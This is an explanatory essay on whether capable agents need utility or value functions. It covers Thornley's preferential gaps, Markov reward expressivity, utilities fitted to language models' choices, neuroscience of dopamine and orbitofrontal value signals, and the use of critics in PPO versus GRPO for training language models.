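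Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Having to choose doesn't guarantee that an agent's preferences are complete, because an agent that picks arbitrarily between two options might not be indifferent between them. Suppose it has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If the dollar makes no difference, the agent has a *preferential gap*.

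An observer could detect such a gap. Suppose the agent picks the egg over the album, then agrees to swap the egg for the album, then refuses to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. The first two choices indicate that it doesn't strictly prefer either item, and an indifferent agent would have taken the dollar.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can be money-pumped. Suppose it starts with the egg and $100. Somebody offers it the album in exchange for both, and then offers the egg and $99 in exchange for the album. The agent has no preference between the album and the egg with either amount of money, so it may accept both trades and lose a dollar.

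Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for the album will keep the album rather than trade it for A−. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to the album.

The rule never forces the agent to take an option it likes less than another one available. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it can see the trades ahead and reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule would cause trouble only if it excluded B, for being worse than A, and left C, which is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A. Turning down A could therefore lead only to worse options, so an agent that knew which trades were coming would have kept it.

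John Wentworth had earlier proposed that an agent trade only for something strictly better. That rule also keeps the agent from losing its dollar, but it misses gains. Suppose an agent with the egg is offered the album for it, and would then be offered the egg plus a dollar for the album. The agent would refuse the first trade because the album isn't strictly better than the egg, so it would never get the dollar.

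The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a 2022 book on money-pump arguments, had already criticised rules like Thornley's. He argues that when the agent holds the album, the fact that it could once have had A gives it no reason to refuse A−. Thornley answers that this objection is about what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is about what advanced systems will do, and such a system might follow the rule just because it works.

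Another critic suggested that the rule makes the agent's preferences complete over time, since an agent that has given up A for B now acts as if it preferred B to A−. Thornley agreed that this would happen, but only after the agent had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. Others asked for an example of a highly capable and useful system with incomplete preferences, and Thornley said he was working on one.

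I think Thornley's rule shows that an agent can avoid sure losses without a single utility function, provided it remembers the options it has refused. Whether training would produce such an agent is an empirical question, so neither side can settle it by proof.

### Worlds, events and other agents

Abram Demski, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), keeps expected utility but denies that it requires a function that scores complete worlds. Suppose an agent wants to press a certain button at some point, no matter when. The function would score a world 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. If time has no end, no finite stretch of history is enough to show that the agent never presses it, so no program can compute this function by examining a world. But the agent can estimate how likely it is to press the button and act on that estimate.

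Demski prefers a framework from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which assigns a probability $P$ and a desirability $D$ directly to events. An event can be as vague as "a parcel arrives tomorrow". The main requirement is that for two events that can't both happen,

$$D(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,D(A) + P(B)\,D(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of receiving a parcel with a book in it, which it values at 10, and a 30 per cent chance of receiving one with a broken lamp, which it values at −2. The desirability of receiving a parcel is then $(0.2 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 2)/0.5 = 2.8$. The agent can split these events into more specific ones whenever it needs to, without ever specifying a complete possible world.

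Desirability in this sense is more like a value function than a utility function over final outcomes, because it estimates how well things will go given a partial description of the world. The averaging rule has the form of a Bellman equation with no intermediate rewards. The rule constrains how the estimates relate to one another, but it doesn't establish that every successful agent must store them.

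A different difficulty arises when an agent's payoff depends on how others respond to its policy. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a way to split $10, and a responder accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Suppose both care only about money. If the proposer knows the responder will reject anything below $4, the best offer is $4. If the threshold is $1, the best offer is $1. Both responders have the same utility function, but their different policies earn them different amounts.

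*Conceptual problems with utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from such cases that values also affect how an agent decides, for instance when a sense of fairness picks one of the possible agreements. Commenters replied that fairness could be included in the utility function, and that the real difficulty is that each player's best strategy depends on the other's. But adding fairness changes the game, and the new game may also have several stable agreements. The objection doesn't undermine von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the probabilities of outcomes as given, but it does mean that knowing an agent's utility function may not be enough to predict what it will do.

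### When a goal can be written as reward

A value function of the kind used in reinforcement learning needs both a utility for each history and a way to divide that utility into rewards that arrive step by step. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of such rewards.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express some tasks. In one of their examples, an agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

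In a small example, a robot alternates between two rooms and turns left or right in each. We want a reward that scores "always left" and "always right" higher than any mixture. For "left, left" to beat "left, right", a left turn in the second room must earn more than a right turn. But for "right, right" to beat "right, left", a right turn there must earn more, so no reward can meet both conditions.

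If the state includes the previous turn, the designer can solve the problem by rewarding repetition. A designer who would accept either policy could instead reward left turns. The result matters most when the reward has to capture everything the designer finds acceptable. Abel and colleagues also give efficient methods for finding a suitable reward when one exists.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the general conditions. Preferences over histories must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, which ensures that an experience adds the same amount whatever follows it. Without discounting, the fifth axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between two coin tosses. The first gives experience $t$ followed by future A on heads, and future B alone on tails. The second gives $t$ followed by B on heads, and A alone on tails.

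The person who cares about the square of their total payment fails this test. Let $t$ be a payment of 10, A a payment of 2 and B a payment of nothing. The first toss averages $0.5 \times 12^2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 72$, and the second averages $0.5 \times 10^2 + 0.5 \times 2^2 = 52$. This person satisfies all four original axioms and has a utility function, but no assignment of rewards to individual payments adds up to that function unless the state also records how much they have already received.

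### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers can measure whether language models choose consistently. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it preferred, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

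They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The predicted probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi(d)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $d$. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

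These fitted utilities predicted new choices better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the diner's, compared with the 25 per cent we would expect from coin flips. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' utilities match a value function. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that had different probabilities of leading to a good ending rather than a bad one, such as 70 and 20 per cent. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations more closely matched a value function computed from rewards at the endings. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models relied on their knowledge of what such situations usually lead to.

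In the best-known result, the researchers calculated from curves fitted to GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the question format contributed to this kind of ranking. A hierarchy of countries appeared when models had to favour one country on a four-point scale, but scores were more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. A forced choice also can't distinguish indifference from one of Thornley's preferential gaps, so it partly imposes the completeness it is supposed to measure.

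Later work has reproduced the basic finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models in four subject areas, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. But a high average can hide systematic exceptions. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has a single ranking and its errors are random noise of the same kind for every item, and it picks X over Y 70 per cent of the time and Y over Z 80 per cent of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time. The models violated this condition too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed fixed.

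For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The utility model in *Utility Engineering* allows different amounts of noise for different outcomes, so it can violate the 80 per cent condition, but it can't produce a cycle like this either.

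Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent on its own. If it uses ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking, though in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ranking carried essentially all the weight. Some models also needed several rankings for city populations, where there is a correct answer, so the mixture can't always reflect competing values.

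Consistent answers would also matter more if models acted on them. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models in *Utility Engineering* named their highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that most such studies ask models what they prefer instead of observing what they choose when a choice seems real. It also cites other 2026 work that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences.

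In a sense, every one-token answer reveals a utility. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains that the softmax rule, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, is the same formula economists use to describe people who choose by utility with some random noise. The scores for "A" and "B" are therefore utilities by construction, much as in Shah's argument about histories. Researchers still need to test whether the same utilities fit when the question changes. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) checks whether one utility measured in money can fit all of a model's numerical answers, and concludes that the answers are not self-consistent.

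Some models appear to calculate expected utility when the question makes it easy. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that models were closer to risk-neutral when they could do the calculation, for example by reasoning in writing before answering. In realistic stories, they were often risk-averse. A model that accepts a gamble when it can calculate the average payoff, but refuses an equivalent one in a story about somebody's savings, is not applying one utility function for money to both. Its consistent answers to the numerical questions may come from applying a formula rather than from a stable attitude to risk.

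## Whether brains choose by computing values

An agent with consistent preferences may behave as if it calculates utilities without actually doing so. The economist Milton Friedman compared such agents to an expert billiards player who shoots as if using geometry, even if the player knows none. Researchers can partly check whether animals and people calculate utilities by recording their brain activity as they choose. Brains are the most familiar general decision-makers, so both sides of the argument about AI cite them.

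### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-known evidence for value in the brain comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. In experiments that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague interpreted in 1997, monkeys received a cue, such as a light, shortly before a drop of juice. At first, the dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the cue, and the juice no longer changed their activity. If the experimenters withheld the juice, firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due.

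The temporal-difference error (the reward plus the new value estimate, minus the old estimate) follows the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey can't predict when the cue will come.

| Event | Reward | New estimate | Old estimate | Error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | burst |
| Cue, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | burst |
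| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no change |
| Expected juice is missing | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | dip |

A signal for reward alone would not move to the cue or dip when the juice is missing. In their review *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020) list similar error signals in several other brain areas. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) says that later findings have complicated the theory "without overturning it". One complication is that dopamine also responds to errors unrelated to reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked mistakes in predicting neutral cues.

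Temporal-difference learning also requires the brain to compare value estimates from neighbouring moments. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) proposes that fixed wiring performs this comparison.

Even if dopamine signals a temporal-difference error, it may only help the brain learn. In an *actor–critic* design, the critic's errors train a policy, which then picks the actions. A brain that worked this way would produce every result in the table without comparing the values of two actions. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* (2017), a brain-imaging study of 39 volunteers, found some signals that fit an actor–critic and others that suggested separate learning of action values.

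### Neurons that track the value of offers

The evidence about choice itself comes largely from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and inferred from their choices how much of one was worth a drop of the other. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three of apple, a neuron that encodes the value of the chosen juice should fire at the same rate whichever the monkey chooses.

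*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises experiments in which some neurons tracked the value of one juice on offer, some the value of the chosen juice, and some the identity of the chosen juice. A circuit that chose by comparing values would need the first kind of signal as input and would produce the other two as output. Imaging studies suggest that people also use a common scale to compare different goods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which disputes this conclusion, describes a study in which activity in part of the same region tracked the exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

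Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that brains don't normally choose by computing values. They use "value" to mean the worth of a single item on a scale common to all goods, which is closer to a reward than to an expected return. They accept that the brain can calculate such values when necessary, but doubt that it usually does.

One objection from Hayden and Niv is that many of these neurons respond differently depending on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment, neurons in monkeys fired weakly for option B when the alternative was a better option, A, and strongly when it was a worse option, C. The neurons may have been adjusting their limited range of firing rates to the options available, but Hayden and Niv think it simpler to suppose that they encoded a preference, which is the result of a comparison rather than an input to it.

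Hayden and Niv also point out that some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relationship. Neurons that only distinguished three juices could produce this pattern. If each neuron's firing rates put the juices in a random order, one in six neurons would happen to fire more as value rises and another one in six would fire less. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which they believed nobody had run, of whether two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together produce the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml.

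Even a genuine value signal might not affect choices. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* cites evidence that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex can bias or disrupt choices, and *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) argues that the values encoded there help cause them. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that rats chose normally when researchers switched off part of the region. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the results of such experiments as conflicting and notes that other areas also carry value signals. If one area is switched off, others may compensate, so normal choices after inactivation don't rule out a role for value.

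### How random activity can look like value

Many researchers have looked for separate action values in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives much of the brain's dopamine. They fit a Q-learning model to an animal's choices, calculate the model's action values on each trial, and look for neurons whose firing tracks the value of only one action. Prominent studies found that 10 to 40 per cent of striatal neurons fired this way.

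In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) showed that this method finds action-value neurons where none exist. They simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, unrelated to any task, and the method classified 42 per cent of them as action-value neurons. It identified the same percentage of simulated neurons that did encode an action value.

Learned values and firing rates both change slowly, and two slowly changing quantities often appear correlated by chance. The standard test for action-value neurons assumes that trials are independent, so it counts many of these chance correlations as significant, and adding more trials doesn't help. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein matched real neural recordings with values from an unrelated simulated task, the test wrongly identified 36 per cent of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per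 cent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons.

One proposed test checks whether a neuron's activity tracks the values from its own session better than those from other sessions. Applying it to earlier recordings from rats' basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, cut the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32 per cent to 3.6 per cent. Chance alone would give about 2 per cent.

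A neuron that encodes a policy can also pass the usual test for action-value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal that learned by REINFORCE and stored no values. Its neurons encoded the probability of choosing each action, yet the test labelled 38 per cent of them action-value neurons. The probability of going left rises with the apparent value of left and falls with that of right, but in a noisy recording often only one of these correlations is strong enough to detect, so the neuron appears to encode the value of a single action.

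Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) responded in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their earlier recordings with four stricter tests. Action-value signals remained above chance in most of the rat brain areas they examined. The session-swapping test gave lower numbers, but the signals still passed it in several areas, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues consider that test too strict for their data because the reward schedules in different sessions were similar.

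Most of the action-value neurons also carried other signals. In the rats, the neurons generally followed the sum of the two action values more strongly than the difference. The sum roughly indicates how good the situation is, which is the information a critic needs, while the difference indicates which action to choose. The results therefore support the view that the brain represents value, but they don't identify a component that compares actions.

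In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) tested whether dopamine can create value signals. Mice turned a wheel left or right to earn artificial stimulation of their dopamine neurons. One direction led to an offer of stimulation 70 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and these probabilities switched without warning. Using a test that allowed for slow drift, the researchers found that 20.2 per cent of the 5,109 striatal neurons they recorded followed the estimated action values.

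Dopamine activity was therefore enough to produce signals that look like action values. But Q-learning, REINFORCE and actor–critic models fitted the mice's choices about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that the mice chose by comparing action values. The researchers used Q-learning to calculate the values because it fitted slightly better than the other models.

### Learning actions directly

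Some experiments favour policy learning more clearly. In 2011, Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw asked people to choose repeatedly between two options and showed them what both would have paid. A learner that estimates values should use each payment to update only the option it came from. According to Hayden and Niv, people's choices and the error signals in their brains suggested that they updated the two options in opposite directions, so a good payment from one also counted against the other. A policy changes this way because raising the probability of one action lowers the probability of the other. However, *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017) found a similar signal and interpreted it as learning about relative value.

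In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won money more often, and separately which of two others lost money less often. When they then had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to pick the losing one, although the other sometimes won money and never lost any. A policy learner might do this because the losing option had been the right choice in its original pair.

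*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), the mouse study that favoured policy learning, also offers a different account of dopamine. Thirsty mice heard a tone and received sweetened water a second later, whatever they did. They gradually learned to start licking before the water came, which let them collect it sooner. The researchers then roughly doubled the dopamine response to the water, in one group only on trials when the mouse had licked early, and in another only on trials when it had not.

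The first group ended up licking early less often than the second, the opposite of what would be expected if dopamine simply reinforced the preceding behaviour. The researchers explain this with a model in which dopamine sets how much the mouse learns from a trial, while a separate error, based on how quickly it collects the water, sets the direction of that learning. When a mouse had already licked early, it tended to do slightly worse than it expected, so learning more from those trials discouraged early licking.

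Longer and stronger stimulation reversed the effect and produced something more like value learning. Such stimulation may therefore make the brain look more value-based than it usually is. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues used one-second bursts, compared with the gentler 0.15-second pulses in this study, so their result may have the same problem.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found that some dopamine signals seem not to depend on reward. They trained mice to go to one side after low tones and to the other after high tones, and measured dopamine in the tail (rear) of the striatum. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved, and rose less as the movement became more predictable from the sound. The size of the reward did not significantly affect this response. When the researchers stimulated this dopamine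 as a mouse chose a side, the mouse became more likely to choose that side again after similar sounds.

Greenstreet and colleagues call the signal an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action the animal took and the action its brain predicted. A system that learns only from this error can't learn which actions lead to reward. In their simulations, such a system started by choosing at random and continued to do so, because it could only repeat its earlier choices. When they combined it with an actor–critic that learned from reward, the two together learned faster than the actor–critic alone.

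The mice appeared to shift from one system to the other. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but a growing effect once a mouse got more than 65 per cent of trials right. On this account, the mouse needs value estimates to find the right action and can later perform it out of habit.

### Choosing by direct comparison

People can also make new choices without working out what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv give the example of the *priority heuristic*, in which a person compares options on one feature and considers the next only if the first doesn't decide between them.

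In the version for gains that Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig published in 2006, people first compare the worst outcomes. If these differ by at least a tenth of the biggest prize, people choose the option with the better worst outcome. In state B of the two-state task, the worst outcomes are 2 for the safe option and 0 for the gamble. A tenth of the prize is 0.5, so the person plays safe without calculating that the gamble is worth 1.5 on average. If the prize were 15, the gamble would be worth 4.5 on average, but the person would still play safe, because 2 is more than 1.5. If the prize were 50, the difference of 2 would be less than a tenth of it, so the person would compare how likely the worst outcomes are. These chances are 100 per cent for the safe option and 70 per cent for the gamble, so the person would gamble.

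Direct comparison can also lead to circular preferences like those of the pizza diner. Suppose someone compares flats two at a time and picks the one that is better on more features. If three flats rank, from best to worst, A, C, B on rent, B, A, C on size, and C, B, A on location, this person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, so they can't be comparing fixed values.

Hayden and Niv also cite experiments in which people looked up one feature for all the options before moving on to the next, which would be an odd way to calculate each option's total value. This evidence is weaker, because people could add up the weighted differences between two options one feature at a time and get the same answer as subtracting one total from the other.

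A bee swarm can choose a nest site well using very rough estimates. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways, but each scout checks only three or four of these features, and not very accurately. Scouts then recruit others to the sites they rate well until one site wins the most support. Hayden and Niv use this example to show that signals inside a decision system can correlate with value without measuring it fully. Still, the swarm relies on the scouts' crude estimates of value, even though no bee calculates a site's total value.

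### The argument from emotion

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution built in emotions that modulate the human value function, and that people may need them to act effectively.

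He didn't name the patient, but the story resembles the case of EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Surgeons had removed a tumour from EVR's brain, and the damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal region. EVR scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt after a bad business venture and could spend hours deciding where to eat. Damasio made a very similar patient, "Elliot", famous in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. *Economic and social values in the brain* confirms that researchers have long linked problems in this region to indecisiveness and poor judgement.

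Damasio explained such cases with the *somatic marker hypothesis*. It holds that bodily reactions, such as a tightening stomach, become attached to options that have turned out badly before and steer people away from them. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested these patients' decision-making with the Iowa gambling task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks.

| Decks | Win per card | Losses per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
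|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, but patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B. A 1997 experiment tested ten healthy players and six patients. After about ten cards, the healthy players began to sweat slightly when they were about to draw from a bad deck, but they reported a hunch about the decks only after about 50 cards. The patients never sweated in anticipation. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly.

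Later experiments weakened this interpretation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to explain their choices. So the bodily reaction may not have guided them before they knew which decks were good. In 2002, Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the task so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players then reacted more strongly before drawing from the good decks, and still preferred them. Patients whose nervous systems can't produce normal bodily arousal have also done well at the task, which is hard to explain if good choices depend on that arousal.

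Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found another explanation for the patients' mistakes in 2005. The bad decks look attractive at first, and deck B has no loss until the ninth card. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage chose normally. The patients may therefore have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay, rather than trouble judging what the decks are worth.

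These cases connect damage in one region with poor decisions, but the region has several functions, and patients lose more than emotion. The gambling task also tests only one kind of valuation. Each draw is complete in itself, so a player must learn each deck's average result but never has to estimate where a choice will lead several steps later. Sutskever's suggestion that emotion shapes a long-range value function goes well beyond what this task measured.

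### What brains can show about AI

If brains do choose by computing values, that would show that the method works, but not that AI needs it. An animal has to learn from a few attempts, can't go back to the same starting point, and may not survive a bad mistake. Value estimates help it learn more from each experience. An AI developer can run thousands of attempts at the same problem and may find it more efficient to average their results than to estimate values. Sutskever thinks the more fundamental difference between people and current models is that the models generalise much worse, rather than anything to do with value functions.

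Even if brains choose without explicit action values, that would not show that AI developers should avoid such values, since evolution may have had no easy way to build a large, accurate table of them out of neurons. Evidence about brains would matter more for AI designed to learn as brains do, which is the kind that the safety researcher Steven Byrnes worries about.

The mice studied by Greenstreet and colleagues seem to use reward predictions to learn a task and then perform it largely without them. This is the closest parallel to current AI practice, in which a language model can be trained with the help of a critic and released without it.

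## Training language models with and without a critic

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model answers a batch of prompts, a checker or reward model scores each answer, and an update makes every token more or less likely according to its advantage. The argument over critics is about how to estimate those advantages. PPO uses a critic to estimate an advantage for each token. GRPO calculates a single advantage for each whole answer by comparing its score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

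### PPO and its critic

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, became the usual method for training language models on human feedback. Its critic is typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. At each point in an answer, the critic predicts the final reward, and developers train it on the rewards the answers receive.

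PPO calculates a token's advantage from the critic's temporal-difference errors at that token and all later ones. This is *generalised advantage estimation*. Without discounting, the formula is

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later errors count. Suppose a model attempts a proof in three steps, each treated as one action, and fails, for a reward of 0. The critic estimates the model's chance of success as 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first step and 0.2 after the second.

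| Step | Critic's forecast | Error | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | falls from 0.7 to 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2, then the proof fails | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the first step gets credit even though the proof failed, because the critic's forecast rose. But if the critic overrates steps like this one, training will encourage them every time. At $\lambda = 1$, the errors add up to the final reward minus the current forecast, so the critic is only a baseline, and its mistakes add noise but no bias. The good first step gets a penalty in this run, and only the average over many runs can show that it was good.

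Long answers make this choice harder. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting in robotics, the actual reward has a weight of 0.6 per cent in the first token's advantage if the answer is 100 tokens long, and less than $10^{-22}$ if it is 1,000 tokens long. At 1,000 tokens, the model therefore learns how to begin its answers from the critic's forecasts alone.

PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the policy. If $\rho_t$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

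$$\begin{cases}\hat{A}_t \times \min(\rho_t,\ 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_t \ge 0\\ \hat{A}_t \times \max(\rho_t,\ 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_t < 0\end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once training has raised a good token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12, raising it further does not increase the training objective. This limit, called clipping, lets developers make several updates from the same batch.

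### GRPO and a group of four answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps this clipped objective but removes the critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, every token in the answer gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

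Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, even in detours, and every token in the other three gets −0.58, even in good steps. If two answers had been correct, the advantages would have been +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones, so dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success extra weight. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division. If all four answers had been correct or all had been wrong, every advantage would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the group. PPO can learn from a single answer because it compares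 the answer's reward with the critic's forecast.

The group mean is also an estimate of value. Venkatraman and colleagues compare it with a leave-one-out baseline, the average reward of the other answers in the group. In the example, this baseline is 0 for the correct answer and 1/3 for the others, which gives advantages of 1 and −1/3. These are the numbers in the third column multiplied by 4/3, so the two baselines give advantages that differ only in scale. On average, the leave-one-out baseline equals the value of the prompt. GRPO therefore estimates how well the model will do on a prompt by sampling several answers, and then discards the estimate. It has no component that can predict the value of a new prompt or a half-finished answer.

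### Why developers dropped critics

Open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 showed how well GRPO could train a reasoning model, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). The developers said that critics use extra memory, that training is simpler without them, and that their value estimates are unreliable.

PPO typically keeps four models in memory. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) lists them as the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the original policy that keeps the new one from drifting too far. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the reward model, and some developers also do without the frozen copy. The critic is then the only large extra network left. Developers also have to build the infrastructure to train the critic and keep it up to date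 as the policy changes. If they train it badly, the simple group average often works better.

Early measurements suggested that critics were often inaccurate. In 2024, Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the critics from PPO runs on mathematics problems. They ran the model many times from the same half-finished solution and compared the results with the critic's forecast. The critics did barely better than chance at picking the best of several possible next steps. The researchers' method, VinePPO, replaced the critic with fresh rollouts from points along each solution and beat PPO despite the extra sampling.

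DeepSeek's researchers also doubted that a critic could learn the task. As Patel summarised their argument to Sutskever, there are so many possible lines of reasoning that it may be hard to learn what each unfinished one is worth, and a model that starts with a wrong idea may go back and change it. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He said that it might be difficult but deep learning could do it, and that he expected value functions to come into use if they hadn't already.

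A half-finished answer has a value even when the model can backtrack, because the value is the chance that this model will eventually get the answer right, including by correcting itself. But the critic then has to predict whether the model will detect its mistake. In some tasks, the critic may also need more steps of computation than one pass through a network allows, as the circuit examples showed.

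Value functions remained out of favour. Even Schulman talks about them as currently unpopular in reinforcement learning, according to an interview summary on daily.dev.

### Attempts to build better critics

VAPO, a method from 2025, addresses the problem with long answers by adjusting $\lambda$ to the number of tokens $H$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.998 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. In both cases, the actual reward has about 14 per cent of the weight at the first token. Some developers also train the critic only on final rewards, so that errors in its forecasts don't feed back into its own targets.

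A critic can also use information that the policy doesn't have. Venkatraman and colleagues, most of them at Mistral AI, call such a critic a *privileged value function*. It might receive the correct answer, working code, or the other answers in the group with their scores. The finished model doesn't come to depend on this information because it never uses the critic.

The extra information given to the critic must not depend on the token it is evaluating. If the critic received the final reward, for example, it could predict that reward perfectly, every advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing. A reference solution is safe because it exists before the model starts writing.

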